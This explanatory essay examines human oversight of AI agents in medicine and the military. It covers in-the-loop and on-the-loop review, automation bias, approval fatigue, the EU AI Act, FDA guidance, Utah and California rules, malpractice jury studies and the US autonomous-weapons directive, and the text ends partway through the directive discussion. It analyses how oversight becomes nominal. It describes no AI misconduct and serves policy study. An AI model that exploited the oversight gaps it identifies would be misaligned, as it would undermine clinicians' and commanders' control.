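# Human oversight of AI in healthcare and national security: supporting rather than replacing human decisions

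## The principle and why these two fields are singled out

Human oversight of AI means the arrangements by which people monitor, check, change, stop or overrule what an AI system does. In healthcare and national security, which includes the armed forces and intelligence services, many laws, professional codes and military policies add the principle that oversight should ensure AI supports the person making a decision rather than replacing them. The principle predates current AI, but it has become harder to apply as AI systems have moved from giving advice to carrying out whole tasks.

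### Two cases and the terms they need

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a woman comes to a clinic with a urinary infection. An AI system reads her record, checks her allergies, looks up the local guideline, chooses the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, calculates a dose and drafts the order. The system is an AI agent, meaning it chooses its own actions as it carries out a task of several steps, whereas an older program would have returned a single score or warning. The doctor sees the draft and a button to approve it. The patient's record does not show that last month another hospital put her on warfarin, a blood thinner that can cause dangerous bleeding when combined with this antibiotic.

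The military counterpart is an agent that collects and compares radio intercepts, drone video and patrol reports, marks a position on a ridge as hostile and proposes a strike for an officer to approve. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes such a decision in which people did all of this work. In August 2009, Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

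A person is in the loop when an action needs their approval first, as when a doctor must sign before the pharmacy receives an order or an officer must approve before anyone fires. A person is on the loop when the system acts without waiting for approval but they can watch and stop it, as when a pharmacist can cancel orders an agent sends or an operator can halt a missile-defence system that is firing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses "human in the loop" more broadly, for anyone who gives feedback, validates output, makes decisions or labels data, so a reader learns little from the phrase alone about who can stop what.

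Augmentation occurs when a doctor and an agent together get better results than the doctor alone. If the pair also does better than the agent alone, that is synergy. Replacement occurs when the agent's output takes effect without a person deciding the case, including when a person approves the output but the approval makes no difference. A doctor who signs every draft within four seconds is in the loop but has still been replaced, because meaningful review takes time, information, competence and the authority to change or reject the output.

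Now suppose the patient's own list of medicines lies on the desk, warfarin included, and the doctor signs anyway. This is automation bias, which means accepting a machine's advice when other available evidence shows it is wrong. The opposite error, rejecting or ignoring advice that is right, is under-reliance. Deskilling, the loss of a person's own ability at a task after relying on a machine for it, takes longer. The American Medical Association (AMA), the main professional body for US physicians, surveyed 1,692 of them in January and February for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). About 88% were at least mildly concerned about skill loss, and the concern was more pronounced among those with under ten years in practice. That figure includes physicians who were only mildly concerned, and it measures worry rather than actual loss of skill.

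### Where the "human in the loop" comes from

According to Mitchell and colleagues, the phrase comes from several fields, each of which gave the person a different job. In aviation, the person prevents unintended harm; in the debate on autonomous weapons, the person authorises consequential actions; and in machine learning, the person's responses become training data. The user of an AI agent can now hold all of these jobs at once, and they can conflict. A doctor who approves drafts quickly to clear a queue may also be teaching the next version of the agent that those drafts were good. Mitchell and colleagues warn of this sort of feedback loop, in which training reinforces poor oversight.

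In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem with this arrangement that she called an irony of automation. The more an automated system can do, the less its operator practises and knows about the current situation, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails and someone has to step in. Mitchell and colleagues think the irony carries over to AI agents, and they fairly call the evidence for this "emerging".

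In weapons, the decision that a person authorises has become steadily more general. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) traces this change from the Norden bombsight of the Second World War, which helped a bombardier calculate when to release. In Vietnam, operators marked a target with a laser and the bomb followed it. By the late 1990s, they entered coordinates. With the target-recognition software now in development, they define a set of targets and an area in which the weapon may search for them. A person decides something at each stage, so "in the loop" can describe both an officer who chooses a particular truck and one who chooses a type of truck and a valley.

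Medicine, by contrast, renamed the technology. Medical Xpress' *AMA adopts policy on augmented intelligence* (2018) reports that the AMA's House of Delegates, which sets its policy, adopted its first policy on AI at the 2018 annual meeting, under the term "augmented intelligence". The report behind the policy, quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Why AMA refers to ‘augmented intelligence,’ not ‘artificial intelligence,’ in new policy*, preferred this term as "reflecting the enhanced capabilities of human clinical decision-making" when clinicians work with these systems. The definition in AMA's *Augmented intelligence in medicine* emphasizes AI's "assistive role" and a design that enhances human intelligence rather than replacing it. Later AMA principles on oversight, disclosure and liability build on this policy, H-480.940, "Augmented Intelligence in Health Care".

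This definition concerns what a system's designers intend. A product can satisfy it and still replace its user in practice, for example if a tired doctor stops checking its drafts. When the AMA announced the policy, its board member Jesse Ehrenfeld went further and argued that AI combined with an "irreplaceable human clinician" can outperform either alone. Only trials can settle that claim. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, the AMA's account of its 2026 annual meeting, still describes AI tools as able to enhance human expertise, "not replace it". By then over 80% of the physicians in the AMA's survey used AI at work, double the share in 2023, though mostly for documentation and summaries rather than prescribing.

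### Why medicine and national security

Banks, courts and airlines also use automation whose errors hurt people. There are seven reasons for singling out medicine and national security, and they need to be considered separately because a reason for holding someone accountable for a system often doesn't justify involving a person in every decision.

Irreversible harm is the most obvious reason for singling out these two fields. Nobody can undo a fatal bleed or call back a bomb. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers cannot list every sequence of actions an agent might take, so testing before release will miss some failures and someone has to assess the agent while it runs. This supports a check before the irreversible step, but not at every step, since a drafted order harms no one while it sits unsent. The best check may not be a person, even when the harm is irreversible. Kahn points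 out that the US Navy instructs F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably and manual correction makes a crash more likely. Irreversibility justifies including a person in the decision only where that person catches more errors than they cause.

Both fields also have a named person who answers for the decision. A doctor can lose their licence, and a commander answers for what the unit does. Ramos told his own commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. The episode is weak evidence that human judgment is superior, since the human judgment in it was wrong, and Ramos grants that an AI system that flagged contradictions in the inputs might have changed the outcome. It is much better evidence for the value of knowing afterwards who decided. Kahn thinks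 this does not require a person in each decision, since the F/A-18 pilot remains responsible without steering, and militaries already have rules for assigning responsibility when a ship runs aground. This seems right, provided that whoever answers for a system has the power to refuse it, limit it or switch it off. Without that power, they can be blamed for the system but cannot oversee it.

When errors are rare, checking every case can introduce more errors than it prevents, even if the errors it is meant to catch are very harmful. If a prescribing agent is wrong once in 1,000 drafts and a doctor signs 40 a day, the doctor meets a wrong draft about once every 25 working days. Suppose the doctor catches half of the wrong drafts but changes one in a hundred right drafts into a wrong one (a false override). Over 1,000 drafts, the review then prevents half an error on average and introduces about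 ten. It is still worth having if the agent's errors do more than about twenty times as much harm as the doctor's, which could well be true for blood thinners but is hard to believe for hay fever tablets. These numbers are made up, but the problem is general. It gets worse when users who face prompt after prompt stop looking closely at what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". One doctor will also see too few errors to notice a pattern in them, while someone who examines the results of a hundred thousand drafts might notice one. Rare errors are therefore mainly a reason to make a person accountable for the system, and to review single cases only where a mistake would do the most harm.

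The best case for having a person make individual decisions is that some require value judgments. An eighty-year-old may prefer a higher risk of stroke to a drug that makes every fall dangerous. A commander has to weigh likely civilian deaths against military gain. No amount of data makes one answer correct. Ramos writes that "AI computes; it does not judge", but some of the essay's examples involve questions of fact. Better sensors may one day be able to tell whether a child crouched by the road is playing, injured or planting a bomb. Deciding what to do while that is uncertain is the value judgment. Kahn hopes that AI will take over technical detail and leave people more time for such choices, including those about compliance with the laws of war. Someone has to make the choice at the time if the right balance depends on the particular patient or street, but if the balance is the same across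 thousands of cases, accountable people can settle it once with a rule.

Patient consent is a reason for human oversight in medicine that doesn't apply to military strikes. In a Pew Research Center survey from June 2026, 72% of US adults thought it extremely or very important that a provider tell them when AI is used, and 81% thought so when AI makes a diagnosis, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *Patients want a say over AI in their care*. The survey also found that 63% wanted more input on whether AI is used in their care, while 21% were comfortable with the input they had. Nearly half were unsure whether a provider had ever used AI in their care. Consent has to be obtained from each patient, but it involves the patient in the decision rather than the doctor. A patient who understands the risks could agree to an AI prescription that no doctor reviews, and a patient who objects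 to AI gains little from a doctor's signature on its output. Consent therefore supports disclosure and a real choice of human care more than it supports compulsory review.

People disagree about how far humans must be involved when a state uses force, and performance figures cannot settle the disagreement. One view is that a killing no person chose is wrong even when the target is lawful, because the state owes the people it kills a human decision. This view requires a human decision for every engagement. Another view is that the state owes its citizens and its enemies a person who is accountable for the weapon, so it is enough for a commander to set the type of target, the area and the hours. Ramos does not fully accept either view. The essay calls it a mistake to remove people from lethal decisions altogether but accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean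 and in structured airspace, so its objection is largely to their use in close combat on the ground. US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which Kahn reads as covering the full range of systems, but the phrase does not specify how much judgment is required.

Secrecy is mostly a problem in national security. Patients, courts, insurers and researchers can learn of a hospital's mistakes, but outsiders rarely learn how often a classified targeting system is wrong, or even that it exists. An officer who can refuse the system's recommendations is worth having but can't replace outside scrutiny, because that officer works under the same secrecy and commander as the rest of the operation and sees only one case at a time. Such a system also needs an independent person, with clearance and access to the records, who is accountable for how it performs overall.

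### How the two fields differ

Grouping healthcare and national security together hides differences that matter when designing a review. The time available for a decision varies as much within each field as between them, although people usually cite it as the difference, contrasting an unhurried clinic with a firefight. A repeat prescription can wait until tomorrow, but a cardiac arrest needs immediate treatment. Similarly, an intelligence analyst may have a week for a question that a platoon leader has to answer in seconds.

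A clearer difference between the two fields is that military systems face an adversary. Enemies study the systems used to hunt them, and Ramos stresses that they deliberately camouflage themselves and hide among civilians. An error rate measured on a training range last year may therefore be a poor guide to a system's performance in this year's war, whereas a prescribing agent's error rate should remain fairly accurate until the patients, drugs or software change.

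Doctors get imperfect feedback on outcomes, because harm may appear months later and have several possible causes. But patients come back, laboratories report results, and someone records deaths. After a military strike, it may never become clear who was in the building. Ramos learned of the mistake by radio almost at once because the wounded were Rangers. If they had been strangers, the platoon might have counted the engagement a success.

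The reviewer's access to evidence may matter most. The doctor can ask the patient what else she takes, which would reveal the missing warfarin, but an officer often sees the target only through the sensors that also feed the agent. By definition, automation bias occurs only when a person had other evidence they could have used. An officer who approves a wrong target without such evidence has not shown automation bias, so only another source of information will help, not training against bias.

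Some of the comparison favours the military. Kahn argues that armed forces can control their users to an unusual degree, through testing, doctrine and rigorous training, and could overtake the commercial sector in managing AI's risks. Healthcare looks easy to overtake on training, since Yesil (2026) reports in *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect* that 89% of healthcare providers used AI in the past year but only 20% had formal training on the tools.

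### What patients tell pollsters

Some also cite public opinion in support of the principle, at least in medicine. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that Gallup found in November 2026 that over half of US adults were comfortable with AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions, provided that a clinician can review and override them. Providers had guessed that the share was lower. Yesil, writing a day later, does not name the poll but reports that 36% of primary care clinicians think their patients are comfortable, with a gap of 20 percentage points between clinicians and patients. If these are Gallup's figures, about 56% of patients were comfortable.

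The Pew survey seems to point the other way. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Pasquini, Yam and Kikuchi, 2026) reports on Pew's survey of 3,488 US adults from 22 to 28 June. According to *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026), from the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, 60% would be uncomfortable if their provider relied on AI for their diagnosis and treatment, 30% would be comfortable and 10% were unsure, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. Among people with higher incomes, 43% would be comfortable, compared with 22% of those with lower incomes.

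Much of the gap between 30% and "over half" probably comes from the wording. Gallup described a clinician who could override the AI, while Pew's question on comfort, as reported, asked about a provider who "relied on" it. These are separate polls, not an experiment, so the difference does not measure the effect of adding a human. Accounts of Pew's findings also differ. Healthcare Dive's *Patients want a human in the loop for AI healthcare tools* (2026) reports that respondents were uncomfortable with AI diagnosis even with a human in the loop, while Pew's own summary describes Americans as open to AI for tasks from scheduling to diagnoses, generally with human review.

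The answers also depend heavily on the task. Pew found 78% open to AI translating health information, a third of them without any human review. For insurance decisions, 46% wanted no AI and 5% would let it decide alone. People seem to consider what could go wrong and whom they trust in each case, rather than apply one rule about humans and machines. Their answers don't show what they would accept from a targeting agent.

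Patients may also want a human involved mainly as a sign of quality. *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby*, from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), reports that participants in one study cared more about how well an AI system performed than about whether a human was in the loop. They also favoured systems with formal oversight, such as approval by the US Food and Drug Administration or validation by the local hospital. One of the researchers cautioned health systems against assuming that clinicians will always have the training, time or skill to oversee AI at each patient visit, or even be available.

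## What health law requires of a clinician's review

Before a hospital uses the clinic's prescribing agent, it must find out whether the law requires a clinician to decide on each prescription, and what the clinician must do for that decision to count. Few laws specify both. Some regulate the product and what its maker must show the user, others regulate the clinician or the hospital, and malpractice law applies only after a patient has been harmed.

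In the United States, the requirements also depend on the state. Legislators introduced more than 280 AI bills affecting healthcare in the first half of 2026, and 22 states had enacted 33 laws by the end of July, according to *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026). A law can require review without defining it in detail. Texas's Senate Bill 1188, which the AMA lists among state laws on AI in clinical care, lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it creates, but leaves the standard for that review to the state medical board.

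### The EU's duties on design

The European Union's AI Act mainly requires manufacturers to build oversight into their systems. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, a category that excludes military uses. In medicine, these are mostly AI systems that are medical devices or safety components of them, and that already need an outside body's assessment before sale. The Act separately lists emergency patient triage systems as high-risk.

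Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. A provider can easily foresee that a tired doctor might approve drafts without reading them, so it should not assume that doctors will always be attentive. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risk, autonomy and setting. The provider can build them into the product, specify them for the hospital to carry out, or do both.

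The person overseeing the system must then be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies. The doctor in the clinic would need to know that the agent cannot see another hospital's prescriptions.
- Stay aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives recommendations for a person to act on.
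- Interpret the output correctly, using whatever tools for interpretation are available.
- Decide not to use the system in a given case, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

A separate article obliges the hospital to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 does not require a clinician to approve each output. Its only rule of that kind is for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A pharmacist who watches the agent's orders and can cancel them might therefore satisfy the article, if the risk were low enough. The duty on automation bias covers only awareness, and a doctor can be fully aware of the bias and still show it. A rule that a human must decide would have to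 come from national medical law or from the EU's data protection rules, which restrict fully automated decisions with serious effects on a person.

The duties do not yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026, reports that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The date for devices may matter less than it seems, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed that these requirements no longer apply directly to medical devices and that device law cover them instead.

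### The FDA's test of independent review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, not how doctors practise, so it has no general rule that a clinician must decide. But it must determine which software is a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software that meets four conditions, which the FDA explains in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026.

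To be exempt, software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information such as records and guidelines, and it must support or make recommendations to a health professional rather than to a patient. The fourth condition concerns oversight. The software must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the recommendation when they diagnose or treat someone. The guidance recommends giving the clinician a plain-language account of the software's purpose, the patients it is meant for, the data it needs, how its logic works and how the developer tested it. It also recommends pointing out missing or unexpected data about the patient.

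So the FDA reviews only the software that a clinician cannot check, and relies on clinicians to review the rest. This is sensible if clinicians do the checking, but the exemption, like the AMA's definition of augmented intelligence, is based on what the designers intend, so a product can qualify even if the doctor never reads the reasons it gives.

The agency also considers that software for time-critical decisions fails the test, because the clinician has no chance to examine the reasoning. It has become more lenient about software that gives a single specific recommendation. Earlier guidance treated this as a sign that the software was a device, but the 2026 revision allows it, as a matter of enforcement policy, where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A single recommendation may suit the doctor better than a padded list, but it also removes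 a prompt to think about alternatives.

If the clinic's agent only recommended trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, gave the reasons and warned that it had no outside pharmacy records, there would be a reasonable case for exempting it from regulation as a medical device. If it sent the order itself, it would be doing more than recommending. An AI that reads brain scans is a device, even if it explains its results well, because it analyses images.

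The FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework, Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform, because hospitals struggle to spot flaws in systems whose workings they cannot see. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the agency to keep its current methods and avoid monitoring requirements that are not based on a product's actual risk.

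### Utah's draft definition

Draft legislation in Utah goes further than the EU or the FDA in spelling out what a clinician's review must involve. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy prepared the draft, "Clinical Artificial Intelligence Governance", with Representative Dave Shallenberger and published it on 24 November 2026 for legislators to take up in 2027. It has no bill number yet, and the office says it may change. The physician Azra Bihorac goes through its provisions in Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026).

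The draft sorts clinical AI into three classes by how much a system can do before a clinician reviews its work. An assistive system may write a draft note or propose a diagnosis, but a licensed provider must make an "affirmative decision" before any clinical action. A directive system acts within an approved protocol, and the provider reviews the action afterwards. An integrated autonomous system can diagnose, treat or prescribe "without meaningful review". The clinic's agent is assistive as long as the doctor makes a decision before anyone acts on its draft. It would be directive if it ordered a urine culture under a protocol and the doctor reviewed the order later.

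Meaningful review requires a licensed provider, with authority to change or reject the output, to assess "the specific output for the specific individual" before the patient receives it. Five practices do not count:

- checking only a sample of the outputs;
- checking an output only once the patient has it;
- making sure only that the software ran or that someone filled in the form;
- letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it;
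- review by a clinician whose workload is too heavy, or whose time or information is too limited, to judge each output properly.

Sampling and later checks can reveal patterns of error, but they do not protect a patient on warfarin whose AI-generated draft was not sampled. Utah's draft also excludes outputs that go ahead unless someone objects, so a person on the loop does not count as performing meaningful review there, a point Article 14 leaves open.

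The rule about overloaded clinicians is the most valuable of the five and will be the hardest to enforce, because it sets no maximum number of drafts per hour and no minimum review time. It also makes some agents hard to classify. If a doctor signs 200 drafts in an hour, each signature looks like an affirmative decision, which would make the agent assistive, but none is meaningful review, which would make it integrated autonomous. The second reading seems better, because the signature makes the patient no safer. Under that reading, a hospital could turn an assistive tool into an autonomous one by cutting staff, without changing the software. It would help if the legislature settled the question.

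The draft would allow directive and integrated autonomous systems to operate only under a regulatory mitigation agreement, the kind of contract behind Utah's prescribing pilots. These agreements are temporary and are made between the company, the AI office and the agency that regulates the activity. They can reduce a fine or give the company time to fix a violation, and they subject the company to regular audits. Under the draft, no agreement could waive malpractice liability.

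Hospitals would also have to record, for every AI tool, its version and class, the patients it is used on, who may act on its output, when a clinician must review or overrule it, who is told of a failure, and who answers a legal claim. They could not make using a tool a condition of employment or payment. The state would enforce these duties through hospitals' licences.

### Utah's malpractice presumption

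Under the draft, neither using AI nor declining to use it would in itself breach the standard of care. Courts would presume that a clinician who acted on a wrong output met that standard, provided the system showed nothing that could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient's lawyer could rebut the presumption by proving that a reasonable provider would have caught the error.

In the clinic, the agent's screen doesn't mention warfarin, so the doctor would start with the presumption in her favour. If the patient's own list of medicines was on the desk, the lawyer could easily challenge that presumption. If there was no list, the case might depend on whether a reasonable doctor would have asked, which a jury would decide afterwards.

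The presumption is meant to keep clinicians from being held liable for errors they had no means of seeing. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Work* describes the aim as putting responsibility "where the real decision was made". But a system that shows less of its reasoning gives the clinician less that could reveal an error, and so may make the presumption easier to keep. The draft counters this by leaving hospitals and developers open to liability, including for how they select, configure and monitor a system. The presumption is also one-sided, because it protects a doctor who accepts a wrong output but leaves one who rejects a correct output with only the general rule that not using AI is not in itself a breach.

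If a system acts before a clinician reviews it, the draft treats whoever controls the system as a healthcare provider, so a patient can sue them for malpractice. Controllers include the developer and anyone with the practical ability to configure, constrain or disable the system, and the patient could recover the full amount from any one of them. Bihorac notes that a hospital that configures a system might also count as a controller.

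This would be a change from the pilots. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, every refill in them carries a licensed physician's name, even where the physician approved only the protocol the AI follows. The name gives patients and pharmacists someone to contact, but it does not mean that anyone looked at the prescription.

### California's signatures and vetoes

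California, by contrast, protects the clinician's judgment but gives little protection to a clinician who uses it to disagree with the software. Bihorac's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) compares four bills that Governor Gavin Newsom acted on in September 2026.

California's governor signed both AB 1979 and SB 503. AB 1979 requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgment when they use decision-support software. It also bars AI from performing on its own any function that the law reserves for a licensed professional. SB 503 requires developers and deployers to identify, document and reduce specified risks of biased impact, and deployers must keep monitoring for them.

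Newsom vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected clinicians from retaliation for overriding decision-support software. It would also have limited a defence in which a party sued over an AI error blames the clinician for failing to override it. He objected that California's Labor Commissioner would end up deciding clinical standards, in which the office has no expertise. The objection has some force, because someone has to judge whether an override was reasonable before finding that a hospital wrongly punished a nurse for it. But that is a reason to give the decision to someone better qualified, and the veto leaves the nurse with none of the protection the bill offered. Newsom's veto message did not discuss the limit on blaming the clinician.

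The other vetoed bill, SB 903, would have let an AI score a mental health questionnaire but required a professional to interpret the result. Newsom thought its restrictions were too broad because a professional would have had to directly approve even routine screening determinations. He invited further work on the subject.

Utah's draft would give clinicians some of the protection AB 2575 promised, because an employer that cannot require clinicians to use a tool has less power over those who ignore it. But a nurse who agrees to use the tool and then overrides it twenty times a week would want more explicit protection.

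### Whether to license the AI itself

All these rules assume that a licensed person practises medicine and that AI either comes under that person's authority or needs special permission. The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, has a model bill for state legislatures that would drop this assumption. The bill would license companies as "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Providers", and their most advanced systems could diagnose, triage, treat and prescribe with no human supervising individual cases.

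Cicero's argument is mostly about access. Its July memo, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), presents licensing as an alternative to the restrictions in California, Colorado and Illinois, and as a way to relieve provider shortages and lower costs. An August document, *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), compares AI with nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who also entered medicine through supervised practice, and says the bill "is not deregulation". The access argument deserves a serious answer where patients would otherwise have no clinician for three months.

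The terms of the bill are harder to defend than its purpose. *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (Bihorac, Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes version 2.1, dated 25 September. Under that version, a company first gets a provisional licence for two years, then a full one when its performance matches "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". If the state has not decided on the application within 90 days, the provisional licence issues automatically on the company's sworn statement, whereas a nurse practitioner cannot qualify through a board's delay. Any rule that materially narrows what the AI may do would need the approval of two-thirds of a governor-appointed advisory board. Cicero defends that threshold as a guard against "professional turf wars", but it would also block a safety restriction supported by only a simple majority.

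Bihorac's main objection is to how the model bill assigns accountability. A physician's licence binds a person whom a board can question and discipline, but under the bill the licence would bind a company. Software would make the decision, and the physician named as medical director would not automatically be professionally liable for it. The company would still have duties and civil liability, so a patient could sue it, although a cap on non-economic damages would apply to companies in the bill's trial programme.

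Idaho and Iowa considered earlier versions in 2026, but neither state passed one. Iowa's bill also had a category of "advisory AI", which gives suggestions to a clinician or directly to a user, and whoever receives a suggestion is expected to review it. Under Utah's draft, only a licensed provider can perform meaningful review. A draft federal bill from Senator Bill Cassidy may add a financial reason to license autonomous systems, because it proposes a trial of Medicare payment for AI that carries out clinical functions independently.

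The AMA also uses the word "licensure", but only for a clinical function, whereas Cicero would license a provider. The AMA's framework of 13 October 2026 is for AI that assumes clinical functions, which goes well beyond the "assistive role" in its 2018 definition. By Bihorac's account, an AI system should earn clinical authority through evidence and keep it by performing well. According to a footnote, this authorises a system for a defined task and is "not licensure to practice medicine".

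The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US physicians, adopted a policy in 2024 under which a physician who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding properly to its recommendations. Physicians should be ready to explain why they followed the AI and should document why they departed from it. This keeps one identifiable person answerable, and that person cannot defend a decision merely by saying that the AI recommended it. The policy is less suited to cases where the physician had no choice about the tool or no way to check it. According to slides from the State of Utah, regulators have no category for systems that behave like supervised practitioners and no established standard for governing AI under limited physician supervision. In April, Utah's medical board recommended that the state suspend one prescribing pilot, arguing that even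 a prescription renewal requires clinical reassessment.

### Who pays for the error

The AMA's liability brief of 29 October would assign responsibility according to each party's authority, access to information and ability to prevent harm. Developers would answer for design, health systems for where and how they deploy a tool, and physicians for the judgment they can meaningfully exercise. According to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, the brief also criticizes indemnification clauses, which can pass a vendor's legal costs to the customer. In November the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they use as intended injures a patient.

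The AMA represents the doctors it proposes to shield from liability, but an Alabama wrongful death case that Bettelheim describes shows why they are worried. The developer of a screening tool for heart abnormalities escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. A vendor can put that term in any contract, whether or not the doctor has the time or information to make a decision. A shield limited to errors the doctor could not have detected would address such cases, while a broader one would also protect a doctor who signs off in four seconds.

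Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues have tested how ordinary people assign blame. In their first study, in the journal *NEJM AI*, more than 1,300 adults judged one of two invented malpractice suits against a radiologist, as Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes. In one, read by 652 of them, the radiologist had missed a brain bleed, and in the other a lung cancer. The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions, which differed only in what they said about AI. The results for the brain bleed were:

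| What participants read about the AI | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI in the case | 56.3% |
| The AI also found no bleed | about 50% |
| The AI also found no bleed, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| The AI flagged the bleed, and participants learned that half its flags are false alarms | 48.8% |

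The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. When the AI had caught it, the share of people siding against the radiologist rose by about 17 percentage points, but information about false alarms more than offset this increase. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the plaintiff when the AI had flagged the cancer, again more than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

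In the second study, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, the team varied the radiologist's workflow. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, reports 282 participants. The AI again flagged a brain bleed that the radiologist missed. About 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag, and 53% sided against one who had also read it beforehand without the AI. The extra reading helped the radiologist's legal case but not the patient, since the hypothetical radiologist missed the bleed both times. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody yet knows whether reading twice reduces blame when the AI also misses the abnormality.

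The participants read short summaries, without lawyers, expert witnesses or other jurors to argue with, so the percentages are poor predictions of verdicts. The direction of the effect is more believable, because an earlier experiment with 2,000 US adults, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, found that physicians who accepted AI advice faced less blame, even when the advice departed from standard care. The pattern may be specific to the US, since Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that court-appointed experts, not jurors, determine liability in some legal systems.

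A law can give a clinician full authority to reject an AI's output while the courts make that authority risky to use. In both of Bernstein's studies, the AI was right whenever it disagreed with the radiologist. Juries likewise see only the overrides that went wrong, because when a radiologist correctly dismisses a false alarm, the patient is well and there is no lawsuit. The legally safe course for the radiologist is to order another scan whenever the AI flags something, which adds cost and worry for healthy patients. In a 2026 survey of 65 radiologists, *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 were concerned about their legal position when they overrode the AI. Bernstein's studies suggest that radiologists are somewhat protected if they form an opinion before looking at the AI's, and if they can show a jury how often the AI is wrong.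 But many departments do not have time for radiologists to form an opinion first, and radiologists can cite an error rate only if someone has measured and disclosed it.

That disclosure will become less dependable for some tools on 28 December 2026, when a federal rule called HTI-5 ends the requirement that certified health record systems disclose how a predictive tool was built and how well it performs. The change affects tools such as those that estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, not the image readers in the jury studies. The government says it will reduce paperwork for developers, and clinicians may lose little day to day if few of them opened the disclosures. But a doctor deciding whether to believe a high sepsis score, and the committee that chose the tool, need to know which patients the developer tested it on and how many of its alarms were false. A vendor that wants to stay outside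 FDA regulation still has to let clinicians review the basis of its recommendations. For anything more, a hospital will have to demand the information in its contracts, and Utah's draft would require the hospital to have that information before deploying the tool.

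## What law and policy require of commanders and analysts

The law of war binds an officer deciding whether to order a strike, whatever tools the unit uses, but it does not set out how much of the decision software may take over. The officer has nothing as specific as the legal definition of meaningful review that doctors in Utah may soon have. In the United States, the main rules on how much software may decide are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), an internal policy that the department can rewrite itself.

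### What the directive counts as autonomous

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It still counts as autonomous if an operator is on the loop, watching and able to stop it, but the directive calls such a system "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It can also handle tasks such as finding and tracking possible targets, ranking them, suggesting them to the operator and timing the shot.

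A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. So an officer who picks out one truck is using a semi-autonomous weapon, while an officer who specifies a type of truck and a valley to search is using an autonomous one. The classification can also depend on tactics. A homing missile that locks on after launch is semi-autonomous if its crew fires it so that only the chosen targets are likely to be in view when its seeker switches on.

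The agent that marks a position on the ridge as hostile is hard to classify under the directive. If it is part of a weapon system, it is semi-autonomous, because an officer still decides whether to engage. If it is a separate analysis tool, the directive may not apply, since it excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". But an officer who approves one proposal after another, with no time to question any of them, is selecting targets only in a formal sense.

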